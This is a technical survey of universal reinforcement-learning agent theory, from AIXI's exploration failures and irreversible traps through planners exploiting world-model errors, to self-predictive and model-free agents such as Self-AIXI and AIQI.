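In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that his proof shows AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, and that the proof applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter call this somewhat surprising, because people usually assume that Bayesian agents handle the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

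Lattimore and Hutter then proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, given a computable discount function. Their proof uses two actions, up and down. Suppose that up always pays 0.5 and down pays nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, three downs in a row reduce the agent's value at the start of the run from 0.5 to about 0.36. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop making such runs after some step $T$. Now suppose the environment is changed so that after step $T$, the third consecutive down and every later down pay 1. The policy never makes the run that would reveal the change, so it earns at most 0.5 per step, while going down forever would be worth 0.81.

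The numbers differ for other discount functions, but the shortfall is always at least a quarter. *A Model-Free Universal AI* notes that this result covers AIXI, which is deterministic.

This theorem holds however much computing power the agent has, but limited computing power makes things worse. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no computable deterministic policy can even be weakly optimal. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, there may be no weakly optimal deterministic policy, even among incomputable ones.

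For ordinary geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found an incomputable agent that is weakly optimal in deterministic environments. It goes through a fixed list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it also starts a burst of random actions, and later bursts are longer. On average, only about 14 bursts start in the first million steps.

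### Three ways to explore more

Thompson sampling chooses a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies it to any countable class of environments that includes the true one. The agent follows the best policy for the sampled environment for one effective horizon, long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and then samples again. At a discount factor of 0.9, covering 95 percent of the discounted future takes 29 steps. In the lever example with $p = 0.05$, the agent would try R after about 20 of these rounds on average, and would then keep pulling it until the end of the round, even if the first pull paid nothing.

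"Thompson Sampling Is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" proves that a Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The true environment keeps a positive probability, so the agent keeps sampling it. When the agent samples a false hypothesis that predicts more reward, its actions test that prediction and the hypothesis loses probability. The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, however. In one of the paper's examples, a better option may become available at any future step, so the agent never stops checking for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value is at least 0.045 below the optimum each time it checks. The paper leaves open whether the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, although later papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it as such.

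Another approach is to explore for information. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent called Inq, which usually takes the action that AIXI's planner would choose but sometimes takes the one that it expects to teach it most. They measure what it learns by how far its beliefs move:

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid \text{new history}) \,\ln \frac{w(\nu \mid \text{new history})}{w(\nu \mid \text{old history})},$$

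where $w(\nu \mid \cdot)$ is the probability it gives to environment $\nu$. In the lever example, the expected gain from one pull of R is $0.05 \ln 20 + 0.95 \ln(1/0.95) \approx 0.2$, while L offers none. With the setting they used in their experiments, Inq would pull R with a probability of at least 0.2 at each step until it had done so. After that it would have nothing left to learn and would stop exploring. Inq also considers longer explorations, since some facts come to light only after many steps in the right order.

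Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as its horizon doesn't keep growing. This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because Inq acts partly at random. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often but never stops, so there is no fixed step $T$ after which it would be sure to miss a change in the environment. Inq is incomputable, as any agent with this guarantee must be. *A Model-Free Universal AI* later proved a slightly weaker guarantee for AIQI, which has no environment model.

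In small simulated grids with one source of reward, Cohen and colleagues found that an approximation of Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10-by-10 grid and better on a 20-by-20 one. They think Thompson sampling fell behind because it acted at random whenever it sampled a reward too far away to plan for.

The third remedy is an optimistic agent, which acts on the most favourable hypothesis its data still allow. It would pull R at the first step however small $p$ was. Sunehag and Hutter proved in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that this works for any finite or compact class of environments, but the class of all computable environments is much larger. They also noted that a Bayesian agent can fail even with finitely many deterministic environments that all have positive weight. The lever example, with its two possible versions of R, is such a case.

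### When a mistake can't be undone

All these guarantees measure the agent's shortfall from its current situation onward, so they omit any permanent damage done by its earlier actions. Suppose, for example, that if R doesn't pay, pulling it also breaks L, so that neither lever ever pays again. Trying R is now worth $10p$, compared with 5 for staying with L, so AIXI would try it only if $p$ was above one half.

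An asymptotically optimal agent can't be so careful. To succeed in the world where R gives reward, it must eventually pull R. Until it does, it can't tell that world from the one where R breaks everything, so it must pull R in both. If $p$ is 0.05, this ruins it in 19 cases out of 20. Every policy then gets zero reward, so the agent has no shortfall and counts as optimal. The optimistic agent would pull R immediately, Inq within about five steps on average, and Thompson sampling after about 20 rounds.

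Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent then tries everything infinitely often, and with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They add that their results apply to every known asymptotically optimal agent even without the assumption about rewards.

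Most reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by studying only environments where every state can be reached from every other. Cohen and colleagues argue that this may have misled the field about safe exploration, because methods designed for such environments don't account for the mistakes that matter most in dangerous ones.

Regret is a stricter standard because it counts all losses from the beginning. It is the difference between the total reward the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. Ideally, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no agent can guarantee this in general environments, because it may get stuck in a trap. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling achieves it if switching to the best policy at any time recovers most of the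 lost value. This condition is very strong under geometric discounting, because recovery has to get faster as time goes on.

Cohen and colleagues' solution, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee lets the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from the result, and it does this less and less often. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, but the agent never has to test a possible trap on its own initiative.

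### What Bayes-optimality secures

A defender of AIXI can reply that it remains Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under its prior. This expected reward already includes the value of exploring. The agent that never pulls R has weighed a 5 percent chance of gaining 5 against a 95 percent chance of losing 0.5, and correctly finds that the expected loss is larger. Anyone who shares its beliefs and discount factor should agree with its choice. The proof that the agent does badly if R is rewarding applies only to the unlikely case.

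Bayes-optimal behaviour can also be much better than the alternatives over any realistic period. Leike and colleagues give an example with one safe lever that gives a reward slightly below 1 and $n$ others, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. If $n = 100$ and the safe lever gives 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe lever and loses 1 unit of reward in 100 steps. Thompson sampling searches for the lever that gives 1 and loses about 50 units.

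In some settings, a Bayes-optimal policy also succeeds in the true environment. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy's value converges to the best possible value in every environment of a class, whatever the history, then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does too. One such class consists of Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable, if the agent's horizon grows without limit. The class of all computable environments has no such policy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI will succeed there.

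Outside such classes, the guarantee is only as good as the prior. An AIXI that does nothing for its whole life because of a dogmatic prior is still Bayes-optimal. Suppose two agents face the same pair of levers with the same discount factor. One starts with $p = 0.05$ and never tries R, while the other starts with $p = 0.1$ and tries it at once, and both are Bayes-optimal.

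## Proofs of how a predictor's errors grow when a planner relies on it

The ideal predictor errs only on questions its data don't settle. A trained predictor also has ordinary errors left over from imperfect training, and a planner can make these very harmful. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example in which an agent picks 0 or 1 twenty times in a row and then receives a reward of 1 or nothing. Every sequence of choices earns the reward with probability 1/2, except for twenty zeros, which earns it with probability 1/4. The learned world model is right about all the other sequences but predicts 3/4 for twenty zeros.

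If the training data come from random choices, a sequence of twenty zeros comes up about once in a million episodes, so a test on similar data would almost certainly miss the mistake. But a planner that searches the model for the best sequence picks this one, which halves its chance of a reward. Any other sequence would have avoided that loss.

### Why planners find a model's mistakes

A planner determines where its model gets consulted, and it favours the branches with the highest predicted reward, some of which look good only because the model is wrong about them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general statistical effect, in which picking the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. If ten levers are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the highest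 estimate is almost certainly 0.6, so the planner expects 0.6 and gets 0.5. It would choose that lever even over one known to be worth 0.55.

*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, bounds the loss from planning with an imperfect model. Let $a^*$ be the best plan and $\hat a$ the one the planner picks. The planner maximizes predicted value, so the predicted value of $\hat a$ is at least that of $a^*$. The loss from picking $\hat a$ is therefore at most the model's error about $\hat a$ plus its error about $a^*$. Errors about other plans do not add to this loss. However, maximizing predicted value favors plans that the model overrates, and these are typically the ones missing from the training data.

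*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. For environments with finitely many states and policies that can vary continuously, the paper proves that every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

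Many of these reversals are tiny, so the paper also shows how far ahead a planner can look before they can become serious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and no forecast of the next state is off by more than $\delta$, reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ are impossible for horizons up to roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. With a $\delta$ of 1 percent, the exact formula rules out reversals of more than one unit of reward for horizons up to 11 steps. Extending this to 101 steps, about ten times as far, requires a $\delta$ of 0.01 percent, which is a hundred times smaller.

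### What a small training error allows

That guarantee requires the model to be accurate in every state, but training only makes it accurate on average. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study the consequences for a passive predictor. In their setting, each training sequence comes from an environment $\mu$ drawn with probability $w_\mu$. The best possible predictor is the Bayesian mixture of all the environments, and a trained predictor's average log loss is higher by a small amount, $\eta$ bits per sequence.

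Averaged over environments, the imperfection adds at most $0.69\,\eta$ to the predictor's total squared error. In a single environment, however, the total error can be as large as a constant times

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}.$$

Only the logarithmic term applies to the ideal predictor. With a universal prior, $w_\mu$ is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. For an environment with a 30-bit program and $\eta = 0.001$, the logarithmic term is therefore about 30, while the other term is over a million.

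To prove that this bound can't be improved in general, Li and Teng take an opening stretch of data to which the mixture assigns a very low probability but which one environment always produces. If that probability is one in a million, replacing the predictor's next 1,000 forecasts with coin flips adds at most 0.001 bits to its average error, because each replacement adds at most one bit and only in one sequence in a million. But in the environment that always starts this way, the predictor guesses blindly 1,000 times in a row.

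Extra training on a neglected family of tasks reduces the problem. If the family makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, its average penalty is of order $\eta/\lambda$, no matter how rare the family was originally.

### Rare tasks and rare actions

Suwandi extends this analysis to agents. The world model predicts percepts from the history and the chosen action, and is trained on data from a behaviour policy $\beta$. The training-error budget $\eta$ is again the excess log loss in bits, now counted over the percepts of a whole episode. Even if $\eta$ is zero, the model can predict anything for actions that $\beta$ never takes.

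When the agent follows a different policy $\pi$, a coverage coefficient measures how far it departs from the training data:

$$\kappa = \max_{h,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(h,a)}{d^{\beta}(h,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(h,a)$ is the probability, under the ideal mixture, that an agent following $\pi$ reaches history $h$ and then takes action $a$. If $\pi$ always takes an action that $\beta$ took in one episode out of 100, $\kappa$ is at least 100. If $\beta$ never took it, $\kappa$ is infinite. The model's average error under $\pi$ is at most $\kappa\eta$ bits.

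The rarity of an action can multiply the rarity of a task. Suppose a task has a weight of 1/1,000, its first percepts identify it, and $\beta$ then takes the crucial action in one out of every 100 episodes of that task. Only one training episode in 100,000 contains both the task and the action. With a budget of 0.001 bits, Li and Teng's construction then allows 100 blind guesses in a row. It would allow one if only the task were rare, and none if only the action were rare.

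Suwandi proves that this happens within a universal mixture. For infinitely many computable environments, the excess prediction error can be of order

$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)},$$

and a matching upper bound shows that it can't be worse than this by more than a constant factor, apart from the ideal predictor's own error. Requiring the predictor to be computable doesn't remove the penalty.

The penalties for the two kinds of rarity don't always multiply, though. At any history, the penalty for the task is its current probability divided by its prior probability. This ratio is 1 until the agent's observations start to distinguish the task from others, so a rare task adds no penalty before then. If that happens only after the rare action, the penalty on later predictions can still be the full product.

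This also limits the benefit of more training data. Adding episodes from rare tasks gives those tasks more weight, but if the same policy collects every episode, the actions it avoids remain just as rare within each one.

### From prediction errors to lost reward

For planning, the important question is how much reward these errors can cost. Suppose that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. Suwandi proves that the learned model's estimate of a policy's value differs from the ideal mixture's by at most

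$$\delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

Here $c$ is any coverage ratio we choose, and $\delta$ is now the probability that an episode reaches a point that the policy visits more than $c$ times as often as $\beta$ did. With $\eta = 0.001$ bits, $c = 10$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the square root is about 0.059 and the bound is about 0.08.

The proof uses a hybrid model that makes the ideal predictions until the episode leaves covered ground and copies the learned model from then on. The hybrid differs from the ideal mixture only in episodes that leave covered ground, which contributes $\delta$ to the bound. It differs from the learned model only on covered ground, where the error is at most $c\eta$ bits. Pinsker's inequality converts this difference in bits into a difference in probabilities, which gives the square root.

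The bound applies to one policy at a time, but a planner's loss depends on both the policy it picked and the one it should have picked. With these numbers, it could lose up to 0.16, plus any loss from an incomplete search. The theorem also doesn't restrict the planner to well-covered policies. In the example with 20 choices, $\eta$ is less than a millionth of a bit, but the coverage ratio is over a million, so the bound is 0.52, close to the model's actual error of 0.5 about twenty zeros.

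Suwandi gives counterexamples to show that neither term can be dropped. For $\delta$, suppose that $\beta$ always takes a safe action that gives reward 0, and the model predicts this perfectly, so its training error is zero. Another action, which $\beta$ never takes, gives reward 1, but the model predicts 0. A policy that takes this action with probability 0.02 has value 0.02, but the model estimates its value as 0. The whole discrepancy comes from the policy taking an action that $\beta$ never takes.

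The loss can shrink only with the square root of the training error, even when the training data cover both actions. Suppose a safe action succeeds with probability 0.5 and a risky one with probability 0.45, but the model predicts 0.55 for the risky one. The planner then takes the risky action, which lowers its chance of success by 0.05. If $\beta$ took the risky action a tenth of the time, the training error is about 0.0029 bits. If the risky action's true probability were 0.475 and the model predicted 0.525, the model's mistake would be half as large. The loss would also halve, to 0.025, but the training error would fall to a quarter, about 0.0007 bits.

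The right choice is hardest to guarantee when the top policies are close in value, as they are here. If the best policy in a finite set beats every other by at least 0.2, and no policy in the set has a coverage coefficient above 10, a training error below about 0.0029 bits guarantees that an exact planner picks that policy.

These results compare the agent with an ideal Bayesian planner, which may itself never try the better lever. They also concern averages over tasks. Suppose two equally likely environments reward opposite actions, so both actions look equally good in advance. A tiny error in the model can then change which action the agent picks. Its average reward stays the same, but it now fails in one environment where it would have succeeded.

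The theorems don't yet cover AIXI itself. They require a finite horizon and probabilities that add up to 1, whereas Solomonoff's original predictor leaves some probability unassigned because a program may stop printing. A fixed budget for excess loss is also unrealistic over an unlimited future. For any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence in which the predictor gives each symbol a probability of at most 5/8. On that sequence, the predictor's excess loss against a universal mixture grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

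### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

These results all assume a model that takes actions as inputs. A model trained on whole transcripts also learns to predict the actions, and Suwandi notes that such training doesn't by itself establish the error budget the theorems need. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, to explain what can go wrong.

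An expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize always opens the right one. A model trained on records of this learns that each box is opened half the time and that whoever opens a box finds the prize. Both predictions are correct for the expert. But if the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random, adds the choice to its transcript, and predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, when the correct probability is 1/2.

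In the records, the expert's choice revealed where the prize was, because the expert's knowledge lay behind it. No such knowledge lies behind the model's own choice. If $\theta$ is the hidden location of the prize, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows, then ordinary conditioning gives

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The model should leave out the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ for its own actions, because that factor treats the action as evidence about $\theta$. It can still learn from the action's result, $o$. Statisticians call an action handled this way an intervention. AIXI's world model already treats actions as interventions.

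The error can outweigh real evidence. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model trained on this expert picks machine 3 twice and wins nothing. The model gives machine 3 a probability of 0.5 of being the best if it counts its own picks as evidence, but under 0.03 if it counts only the results. When Ortega and colleagues let such a model act by imitating the expert, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they show.

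More data of the same kind doesn't correct this, because the records are accurate and lack only the expert's reasons. The remedy they propose is to let the model act during training and have the expert show what the right action would have been, which isn't possible with recordings alone. The problem disappears if the expert had no hidden information, and it is small if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew. They think it also affects language models, whose own earlier words become part of the text they continue. A chatbot that has guessed what is on a menu may treat its guess as information about the menu.

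### A universal predictor of whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether a universal predictor would resolve this problem by itself, given enough experience. They study a variant they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts and uses the resulting forecasts of percepts for planning. The weight of each hypothesis now also depends on how well it predicts the agent's actions.

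This can prevent the predictor from learning even a trivial environment, such as one where every percept repeats the agent's last action. AIXI's world model learns this environment whatever the agent does, because the program that copies the action always fits and keeps its weight. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy.

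The sequence is incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter chose it adversarially. They don't know whether joint AIXI would produce such actions. They consider the worst case because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of the hypotheses describes the process that produces its actions. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 restores learning in every deterministic environment. Whether it also works in random environments is an open problem.

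Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents predict their own actions along with their percepts, defend treating one's own actions as evidence in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the copy does, so an agent that considers only the effects of its action defects and gets 1. An agent that instead treats its choice as evidence of what its copy will choose cooperates and gets 3.

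In the two-box example, the expert's knowledge linked actions to outcomes in the records, but that knowledge is absent when the model acts. In the twin game, the link still holds because the shared program determines both players' choices. An agent that predicts its own actions has to learn which kind of case it is in. The guarantee that its predictions converge requires its hypotheses to include the true process behind both its actions and its percepts, and ordinary AIXI's hypotheses don't include that process. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets a class of hypotheses include agents that reason about that same class.

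## Universal agents without a separate planner or an environment model

AIXI's planner searches a world model to the end of the agent's life. This search takes an enormous amount of computation, and if the model is imperfect, it also favors plans that score well because of the model's errors. Several newer designs keep a universal predictor but use it to predict something else, such as the agent's own future actions or the reward it will collect. Most of them can then choose actions with a one-step comparison, and one has no environment model at all.

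### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, starts from the observation that AIXI wastes computation by planning from scratch after every percept and discarding its work from the previous step. Game-playing systems such as MuZero avoid some of this waste by training a network to predict which move their search will choose. Self-AIXI, the agent proposed in the paper, extends this idea by replacing as much planning as possible with predictions of its own actions.

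It has two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture of environments, $\xi$, which predicts percepts. The other is a mixture of policies, which predicts the agent's own actions:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h).$$

Here $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the weight of policy $\pi$ after history $h$. It rises whenever the agent takes an action that $\pi$ predicted better than the other policies did. Together, the two mixtures can estimate how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts:

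$$Q(h,a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid h,a)\Bigl[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \zeta(a' \mid hae)\, Q(hae,a')\Bigr].$$

Self-AIXI maximizes only over the present action, choosing the one with the highest $Q$. At every future step, its recursion averages over the actions the agent expects to take, whereas AIXI's recursion takes the maximum over actions.

Suppose $\zeta$ at first predicts random behaviour. The agent picks the action that would be best if it acted randomly from then on, which is usually a little better than acting randomly now. As $\zeta$ learns to predict these better choices, the action values are based on a more capable future self, and the next choices improve again. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same effect for an agent that searches $k$ steps ahead. Once its self-model has learned to predict $k$-step planning, another $k$ steps of search amount to planning $2k$ steps ahead, and so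 on.

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's, both measured in the mixture environment, shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the second assumption means that the actions the agent rejects would not lead to situations where it falls much further short of the optimum than it does on its actual path. They conjecture that this second assumption holds except in exotic cases.

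A small example shows how it can fail. In every round, the agent chooses between two rooms. Room A gives a reward of 0.6. Room B has two buttons, and the agent knows that one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. AIXI would enter B and collect 1. Suppose that Self-AIXI considers only two policies. Both choose A, but in B one would press the rewarding button and the other would press the useless one. If the policies have equal weights, $\zeta$ gives each button a probability of one half, so B looks worth 0.5 and the agent chooses A. If it ever entered B, it would press the rewarding button, so the first policy describes it exactly. But it never enters B, so it never gets evidence that distinguishes the two policies, and it receives 0.6 in every round. The same problem arises with the lever the agent never pulls again, but here the mistaken prediction is about the agent's own actions.

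A little random exploration solves the problem. If the agent acts at random 2 percent of the time, it enters B about once in 100 rounds and almost always presses the rewarded button there. If both policies include the same exploration, one such press raises the correct policy's weight from 0.5 to 0.99 and B's estimated value to 0.98. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that Self-AIXI with this kind of exploration eventually comes within a small margin of the optimum in the true environment, where the margin depends on the exploration rate. The proof doesn't need the off-policy assumption, but the agent's own policy must still be in the class.

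### The grain-of-truth condition

A Bayesian mixture's predictions are guaranteed to converge to those of the true hypothesis only if that hypothesis has nonzero prior weight. This condition is called a grain of truth, after 1993 work by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. As in Solomonoff's bound, the limit on the mixture's total error rises as that weight shrinks, and there is no limit if the weight is zero.

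AIXI meets the condition if its environment is computable. An agent that predicts itself also needs its own policy among its hypotheses. This requirement is circular, because the policy depends on the agent's predictions, which depend on its hypotheses.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two players who predict each other. Suppose that player 1's best policy is missing from the policies that player 2 considers. Adding it changes player 2's predictions and perhaps its best policy, which may now be missing from the policies that player 1 considers. Adding that one may change player 1's best policy, and so on. A suitable class must already contain the agents that reason with it. Catt and colleagues assumed that such a class exists for Self-AIXI and left finding one to future work.

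One solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program print 1 with a probability above $q$?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with a probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes with a probability of one half. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer when the probability equals $q$.

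The hypothesis class can then consist of everything that a program can compute with the oracle's help. An agent that uses the oracle, and breaks ties at random when the oracle's answers require it, is itself in this class. Benja Fallenstein and others proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and later work found some that are limit computable. Meulemans and colleagues, and independently Cole Wyeth and others, showed that this method gives Self-AIXI its grain of truth. This condition can therefore be met in theory, but no practical agent has such an oracle.

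### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs an environment model to work out its values. AIQI, which Yegon Kim and Juho Lee introduced in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts the values directly. Its name stands for Universal AI with Q-Induction. The quantity it predicts is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps,

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\bigl(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\, r_{t+H-1}\bigr),$$

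rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps this return between 0 and 1. Once $H$ steps have passed, the agent can calculate the return that followed an earlier action and write it into its record beside that action. Its hypotheses are rules that take the annotated record and a new action and give a probability for each possible return. Only the returns change the weights of these rules, so AIQI never has to predict an observation.

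At step $t$, the returns for the agent's last $H-1$ actions are not yet available. AIQI therefore annotates only every $N$th step, with $N \ge H$, and runs $N$ separate predictors, one for each possible starting point.

The agent calculates the expected return for each available action and takes the action with the highest. With a small probability $\tau$, it acts at random instead. It doesn't simulate future percepts.

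Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall from the best possible value eventually falls below any margin $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance and stays below it, provided the designer sets $H$, $M$, $N$ and $\tau$ to suit the margin. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the conditions require a random action in at most one step out of 1,000, returns in increments of 0.001 or finer, a horizon of 66 steps and a spacing $N$ of at least 104. With $N = 104$, the agent would run 104 predictors, each learning from less than one percent of the agent's steps.

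The proof first shows that AIQI's forecasts converge to the true returns of its own behaviour. Exploration matters here, because it gives every short sequence of actions a positive probability, so the forecasts also become accurate for short detours that the agent would rarely take. The action with the highest forecast is then nearly the best one, given how the agent will behave later. Let $\delta_1$ be the value the agent loses by not taking the best action now, if its later behaviour stays the same, and let $\delta_\infty$ be its full shortfall from the optimum. The two satisfy

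$$\delta_\infty(\text{now}) \le \delta_1(\text{now}) + \gamma \cdot \text{expected } \delta_\infty(\text{next step}),$$

where the expectation assumes a suitable choice of the next action. Applying this again and again turns the full shortfall into a discounted sum of one-step losses. If each is at most 0.005 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the sum is at most 0.05.

The theorem requires a grain of truth, which for AIQI means its hypotheses must include the true distribution of returns under its own policy. Reflective oracles can again supply this. Like the guarantees for other agents that never stop exploring, this one doesn't cover irreversible damage from earlier actions.

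Before AIQI, every agent proven optimal in general environments had used an environment model, and researchers had repeatedly listed finding a model-free one as an open problem. AIQI's return predictors may still contain an implicit world model, since a program might simulate the environment to forecast returns.

### Learning from someone else's history

AIQI predicts the returns of whichever policy produced its record. If the agent's own policy produced the record, later returns reflect each improvement in its behaviour. If another agent produced it, AIQI learns how much reward followed that agent's actions, which also depends on what that agent did next.

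*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that this can lead to bad choices even after unlimited experience. In a simplified version of its example, each episode consists of several actions and ends with one reward. The reward is 1 for playing action 1 every time, 0 for starting with action 1 but deviating later, and 0.2 for starting with any other action. Suppose that the person who produced the record played action 1 throughout in only a tenth of the episodes that began with it. In the record, the average reward is then 0.1 after starting with action 1 and 0.2 after starting with any other action. AIQI learns both averages correctly and therefore avoids action 1.

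An agent with a world model could do better with the same data. In the record, an unbroken run of action 1 earns 1, so a planner would choose that run however rarely the previous player completed it. Hutter's 2002 theorem implies that AIXI finds the best policy here, since one policy is optimal in the only environment under consideration. AIQI might recover after it takes control and its own returns enter the record, but the proof relies only on its loss in the next episode.

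### Experiments with computable versions

Neither Self-AIXI nor AIQI can run as defined, so both papers tested simplified versions against MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the universal predictor with context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of earlier bits. It replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and samples the promising ones more often.

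Catt and colleagues changed only how this agent chooses actions when it plays out simulated futures. The original chooses them at random, while their version uses a second context tree to predict what the agent itself would do. They ran both versions for 10,000 steps in each of five small environments, with 500 simulated futures per decision. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps.

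| Environment | MC-AIXI-CTW | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

They saw no significant difference in the first two environments and a clear advantage for self-prediction in the other three. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the gap. They also note that the original agent can reach optimal performance with more data and computation. More importantly, the self-predicting version still used tree search, so the experiment is evidence that a self-model can make a planner more efficient, but it doesn't test whether a self-model can replace the planner.

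AIQI's experiment is a better test of that, because the computable version has no search. Kim and Lee ran it eight times each on Kuhn poker, the 4×4 grid and biased rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent plays rock again after winning with rock. They published learning curves instead of final scores. In all three environments, AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time.

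The comparison favours an agent that decides quickly. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000. Kim and Lee also cut MC-AIXI-CTW's search on the grid to 40 simulated futures per decision to save time. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can also reach optimal performance, but with orders of magnitude more computation. The tasks need little foresight, with horizons of 2, 4 and 12 steps.

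### Ortega's imitation agent

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, removes the reward from the definition of the agent. His universal mixture consists of programs that generate whole transcripts, so each hypothesis predicts both what the world will do and which actions will come next. The agent treats its own actions as interventions, and only the world's responses change the weights. It then chooses an action by sampling from

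$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_p w(p \mid h)\, \nu_p(a \mid h),$$

where $w(p \mid h)$ is the current weight of program $p$ and $\nu_p(a \mid h)$ is the probability that $p$ gives to action $a$. The agent could equally pick one program at random, according to the weights, and do what that program would do next. Thompson sampling also acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, but it pairs each environment with its optimal policy, so someone has to do the planning in advance. Ortega lets the data determine which actions go with which predictions.

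Suppose the environment determines some of the answers on a worksheet and the agent has to supply the others. The agent's own answers don't count as evidence, so a program that gives correct answers throughout fits the evidence no better than one that is correct on the environment's answers but gives nonsense for the agent's.

Ortega's solution is to flip a coin to decide who fills in each blank. The odds may depend on the past but not on the coming answer, so the answers the agent sees are a fair sample of those it will have to give. The agent can't tell beforehand which blanks will be its own, so it must use the same rule for all of them.

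His main theorem compares the agent's answer with the one that the world would have written in the same place. The expected divergence between the two distributions, summed over all the agent's turns, is at most

$$r \ln \frac{1}{w},$$

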